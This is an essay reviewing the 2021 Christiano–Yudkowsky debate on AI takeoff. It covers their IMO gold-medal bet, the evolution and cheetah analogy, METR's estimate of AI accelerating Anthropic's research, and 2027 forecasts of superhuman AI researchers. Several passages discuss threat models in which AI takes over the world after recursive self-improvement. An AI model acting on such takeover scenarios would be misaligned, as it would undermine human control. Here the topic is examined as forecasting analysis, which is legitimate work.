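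Christiano's 4% forecast held up, though in 2024 that depended on its detailed terms. Problem 6 that year was an algebra problem about functions satisfying a certain equation, and problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a sequence. The exception in the rule therefore applied, so problem 3 was the one that counted, and DeepMind's systems did not solve it. They did solve problem 6, which only five students had solved. Without the exception, the forecast would have held up only because of the time limit. In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted, and neither company's model solved it.

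In 2022, a commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania thought Christiano's 4% and 8% were too close together. The commenter argued that on a paper like the one from 2015, a machine could score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve a combinatorics question set as Problem 6. The 2025 models scored 35 points and failed to solve Problem 6, which was a combinatorics question.

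Christiano gets no credit over Yudkowsky for the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky never gave odds on it. The same goes for a side bet that Christiano suggested in November 2021. He gave an AI that won gold only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky, expecting AI to jump past the human level, might say 50% or more. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50%, Christiano would have won log₂(0.8/0.5), about 0.7 bits, and recovered most of what he lost on the medal.

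The best announced score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but that gain looks more like steady progress than a leap. In 2021, Christiano had described a likely course in which a decent first result would bring good publicity and someone would then make a larger effort to finish the job.

### How Christiano settled up

Christiano confirmed that he had lost, and the Manifold market on the bet resolved yes on December 9, 2025. He had said in 2022 that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, without solving the hardest problem, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. By his own rules, he should therefore have ended up somewhat below 40% on transformative AI by 2040 and 50% on hard takeoff. He has apparently not published his updated figures.

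Christiano had explained his forecast earlier in 2025, before that year's contest, in a long comment on the page of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His snap judgment in 2021 had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He blamed the common habit of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are, and the fact that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they most disagreed. Within a week, he had corrected much of the error by looking at past contest papers. He had seen no AI progress in that week, so he argued that the mistake was not really about forecasting AI. He also conceded that the same bias and a wish to be consistent had lowered his final estimate.

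But he did not blame the whole miss on that. Public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. This fits his odds quite well, since an outcome he gave an 8% chance should need progress at around the 92nd percentile.

He was further off about the method. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would solve the more mechanical problems in an easy year, when 28 points or fewer earned gold. He thought such a machine could win in 10–20% of years. DeepMind's 2024 systems fitted that description well. The 2025 winners were language models, and gold that year took 35 points, so four solutions would not have been enough. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, one-off combinatorics, and judging by problem 6, they still couldn't in July 2025.

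### Did the gold medals show anything new?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the medals showed very little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. Chen rated the five problems the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they missed at 50. Only one other IMO exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

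AI had already solved harder problems than the ones it solved at the 2025 IMO. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The 2025 IMO therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and those far beyond it. The models' proofs also mostly followed the obvious route. On problem 1, a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller copy of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

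Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each submitted a single answer per problem and all five proofs were complete. This reliability deserves more weight than it got. A model that solves each of five problems half the time will solve all five only 3% of the time, and a 90% success rate on each raises that to 59%. The public models available that July did much worse. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, cites an independent test in which the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31% on the same exam, or about 13 points, when a bronze medal required 19.

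The comparison with AlphaProof also leaves out the conditions AlphaProof worked under. People translated its harder problem by hand, and it computed for days, which is why Willison found the 2025 result much more impressive. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had set the baseline for general language models at two problems out of six on the US olympiad. The 2025 result of five out of six is a lot better, even on an easier exam.

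Still, the central point about difficulty holds, and it matters for the bet because both companies might well have missed the medal if problem 3 had been slightly harder. The mathematician Daniel Litt has since remarked, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that basically every frontier model has won gold on the last IMO, but later successes on the same exam don't show that either company would have won the medal with a harder problem 3.

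The most useful fact for the dispute about takeoff may be that a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems in 2025 using formal proofs. Three teams using different methods got the same result in the same month. The field was less neglected by then than when Christiano wrote his list, and he expects roughly this kind of similar progress across teams in a crowded field.

### The bets that never formed

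Yudkowsky stressed that they reached the IMO question only after he had offered other bets, including the ones on $10 million programmers and a $10 trillion training run that Christiano turned down. Christiano assumed that both men expected society to eventually spend more than $10 trillion on a single model, so they could disagree only about the order of events.

Economic growth was a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano offered a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, with automation as the evident cause. Four such years would compound to growth of at least 46%, which is well short of the doubling in his test for slow takeoff but far above anything on record.

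Yudkowsky would have had trouble collecting on the bet, because he expected the world to end before any four-year period of fast growth. Christiano suggested paying him once such a period had clearly become impossible, for example if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano himself found this unsatisfying, since the payment would come just before the end of the world and depend on fairly arbitrary conditions. Dropping the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's odds but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

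### Is it a fault not to bet?

One critic later complained that Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had gone "nowhere, or barely anywhere", and called the IMO bet weak and unrelated to the real dispute. A defender replied that endpoints can be easier to predict than paths. For example, people could use physics to predict that they would one day send a probe to the Moon long before they could predict the year, or what rockets would look like five years on. Yudkowsky claimed to know only where AI was heading, not how it would get there. He had also repeatedly offered to bet, at least weakly, against a large pool of predictions if Christiano would write one.

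The critic still objected that under that arrangement only Christiano would risk being wrong, and Yudkowsky would judge him against a standard nobody else could see. The critic also didn't want to give Yudkowsky credit for the hours he had spent looking for bets, arguing that a community that rewards trying will soon reward people who only appear to try.

The defence is coherent and the Moon example is good, but someone who forecasts a Moon probe from physics can show the calculation. A forecaster who passes up short-term tests needs some similar way to persuade people. Yudkowsky had also made claims about the path. Christiano said he was eager to bet largely because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. That is a claim about how well they forecast, and short-term bets are a good way to check it.

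Making more forecasts would not have taken much work. Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling a public forecast he thought was silly, and he hoped to build a small portfolio of such bets. If he had done the same with thirty other Metaculus questions, Christiano could have given his own probability for each, and by 2025 they would have had far more than one bit of evidence to argue over.

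## What human evolution was said to show, and what AI has done since

While they were discussing translation on November 4, Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past instead, because the past is concrete and people can often look up more detail. He picked the evolution of human intelligence. He thought it looked much more like his picture of AI than like Christiano's, because one species had won everything, with no competitors.

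Christiano conceded that humans, as the winners, had taken more than his account of AI would predict. He said only that humans did have competitors, though they were tens of millions of years behind.

### The investor in cheetahs

Much of Christiano and Yudkowsky's next exchange was about cheetahs. Yudkowsky used the letter G for whatever brains produce when they produce general intelligence. In his account, a creature with a little G loses to one with a specialized body, but a creature with a very large amount beats everything. He said humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth a thousand years ago, because going faster than a cheetah takes more G than people had by then.

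He then imagined replacing natural selection with an investor who can copy competitors and fund whatever promises a return. An investor in speed would have funded the muscles and tendons of cheetahs, and might have envied falcons, but would have seen no reason to copy humans until very late.

Yudkowsky was disputing Christiano's claim that AGI would come out of a crowded field. He argued that if AGI resembles early humans, it would earn little until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful, so investors would put their money into the AI equivalents of cheetahs, such as factory robots.

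### What evolution lacked

Christiano restated the analogy as two matched sequences. The first is a series of human ancestors, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(n), which builds cars. The second is a series of AI systems, AGI(1), AGI(2) and so on up to AGI(n), which takes over the world and may build some profitable robots along the way. Natural selection working on cheetahs corresponds to engineers working on robots. Yudkowsky accepted all of this and added that if AI repeated the human story exactly, AGI(n) would be able to build better robots about an hour before it could take over. He said this was not his median estimate, but it was what had happened historically.

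Christiano objected that engineers can use AI to help with design, whereas evolution could not use early hominids to design a better cheetah or a better hominid. The cheetah story is about when an AGI can run as a better robot, but Christiano wanted to know when AI starts replacing the people who design robots and AI. That might happen an hour or two years before the decisive point. He expected years, because "the AGI line is mediocre before it is great", and even a mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, especially on AGI. He also pointed out that evolution had never selected chimpanzees or humans for being good at science.

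Yudkowsky replied that AI replacing humans at designing better robots sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had.

The analogy shows that a general ability can look like a bad investment for a very long time, but it is a poor guide to how long that lasts when developers choose what to train for and can sell each version. Yudkowsky doesn't apply every lesson from evolution to AI either. He said that humans becoming fairly nice is no reason to expect nice AI. Christiano said he could sympathize with Yudkowsky's conclusion if he believed both that AGI is on a separate branch of technology from useful AI and that this branch stays inefficient until it is close to explosive self-improvement.

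They also disagreed about whether one project could win everything. Christiano argued that companies, unlike species, can pool money and staff. He guessed that a year of software progress is worth about a doubling of hardware, so even a brilliant small team would need a lot of hardware to compete. Yudkowsky correctly answered that small teams had regularly beaten large software companies between 1980 and 2000, but those teams did not need data centers.

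The cheetah investor turned out to be a bad model of the 2020s, because investors poured money into language models, now the leading line of AI, while the models were still mediocre.

### Measuring AI's help with AI research

Experiments are the cleanest way to measure how much AI helps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, has run two. In the first, as Willison describes it, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects in early 2025, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

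METR (2026) began a follow-up study in August 2025 with ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning group and by 4% for the newcomers, though both margins of error include no effect.

The programmers' growing reluctance to work without AI weakened the second experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. It regards its results as a likely lower bound on the effect and as very weak evidence of its true size.

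AI developers' own figures are far higher. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

Code is only one part of research, so a better measure is how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had been growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95%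 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that estimate.

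In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

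Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

- Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra allows for two to three times.
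- Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays on its old course, output grows with the square root of labor. A two- to threefold gain then needs four to nine times the labor.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. The agreement is striking but isn't strong confirmation, because the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

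### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80% of METR's factor of two to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gave an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Three months before, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

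Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They estimated its date in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
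| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that show a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the contributors now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

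Several of these methods use the same year of data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. Its forecasts have also moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

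There are also signs that the remaining part of research is the harder part. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models some tasks that depend on judgment, including designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

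### Did partial automation come first?

AI did go through a mediocre stage. By 2026 it was doing a large share of the work at a leading company, and no AI was close to taking over the world soon afterward. If the stage is counted from 2025, when Anthropic's code output per engineer began to climb, and superhuman researchers arrive in late 2027, it will have lasted two to three years. That matches what Christiano meant when he said it would last years.

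In a November 2021 discussion, he said that by the time AI did most of the research, progress would be perhaps twice as fast as with people alone, and that each further doubling of efficiency would take less time than the one before. METR's estimate is very close to his twofold figure, though people at Anthropic still choose the research directions.

His predicted dates were too late, as with the olympiad. When asked what larger models and known techniques could do within five years, he expected "crappy versions" of theorem proving and automated research, short of human level. He gave perhaps a 10% chance that by then a system would clearly be on track to improve itself, slowly and with the judgment of a dumb kid. He put the chance much higher if someone made a serious effort. The five years ended in November 2026. People did make a serious effort, and the results are better than he described.

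Yudkowsky's remark about the end of the world is still unresolved. It concerned AI that replaces human designers, and so far AI has made them faster. If AI fully replaces them in 2027 and overwhelming AI follows within weeks, Yudkowsky will have been right about that last step and Christiano about the years before it.

### A gear or a dial

On November 5, Yudkowsky said he pictured the start of the end as somebody adding a missing gear, after which things begin to happen. They may happen slowly at first, while people still have to push, but at some point the changes build on one another quickly. He contrasted this with someone turning a dial up 50%, so that things go 50% faster every year. Christiano didn't feel that GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality". He expected continuous improvement from larger models, known training methods and simple ways of using more computation on each answer.

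Reasoning models are the best candidate for a gear since then. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

That is clearly a jump, but broader measures moved less. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt saw faster progress but no very large jumps.

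Later measurements are harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a rise from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the margin of error on the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the actual increase could be tiny or enormous.

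Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's internal version of this scale, where scores have climbed faster since October 2025. According to Hong, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's own version in late 2026.

The new training method that may have sped up AI progress came from one of the best-funded companies in the field, and competitors had their own reasoning models within months, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. Yudkowsky can fairly say that the method preceded the acceleration, and that his description of people pushing something along until it starts to build on itself fits 2026 rather well.

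Unfortunately, it fits Christiano's view too. One participant in the 2021 discussions made the point with a small equation, in which A is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and r is how strongly AI helps to improve itself:

dA/dt = h + rA

Progress is linear while A is small and exponential once rA is much larger than h. The change is gradual, but it makes the later years look very different from the early ones. The pace reaches twice the human-only rate when AI contributes as much as people do, and METR estimates that Anthropic is a little short of that. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. If that growth continued exponentially, the pace would double about once a year.

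A single jump followed by a return to the old pace would have fit the gear picture better than a bend in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. Including Anthropic's unreleased models changes that jump into a continuing acceleration. The leading labs' public record may therefore be a poor place to look for jumps, because a lab can make one months before outsiders see it.

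### Brains and bodies

In the argument about evolution, Yudkowsky said that early humans didn't support Christiano's view, because they couldn't compete with other animals at most things animals do. This baffled Christiano, who thought human brains were great at basically everything, including moving a body. He said that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant even without using tools, probably after some practice and certainly after a little evolution to fix any problems. He also thought that research and good factory robots need similar brains, so progress on one is progress on the other. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement.

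Christiano admitted that he didn't know much about animal movement, but he expected sensible experts to agree with him and to find that the comparison with big cats wasn't close.

They would agree with part of it. O'Neill and colleagues found in 2017 that chimpanzee muscle produces about 1.35 times the force and power of human muscle, so much of a chimpanzee's advantage in wrestling comes from its body. Unlike a cat's, the human motor cortex connects directly to the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles. But elephants were a poor example, because their brains have more neurons than ours. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion in an African elephant's brain in 2014, three times the human number, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Dragonflies have tiny brains and still catch most of the prey they chase. Specialized brains can evidently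 be superb at specialized movement. The rest of the claim can't be settled, because nobody can perform the transplant that would test it.

AI offers a different test, and so far it has learned research much faster than dexterity. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. No robot handles unfamiliar objects as well as an ordinary adult.

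This order is evidence against a strong reading of Christiano's claim, in which one kind of brain does both jobs about equally well. It fits better with a weaker reading, in which the same kind of brain is useful for both. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics system on the same Gemini model that answers questions and writes code, and other developers have also built on models of language and images. What these models learned from text and pictures helps a robot follow instructions and recognize objects it has not seen before.

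The lag may also have little to do with brains. Robots have worse hands and a poorer sense of touch than people, and developers have no record of physical skill comparable to the text on the internet. A fair test would need a robot with good hands and as much training on physical tasks as language models have had on text, and nobody has built one.
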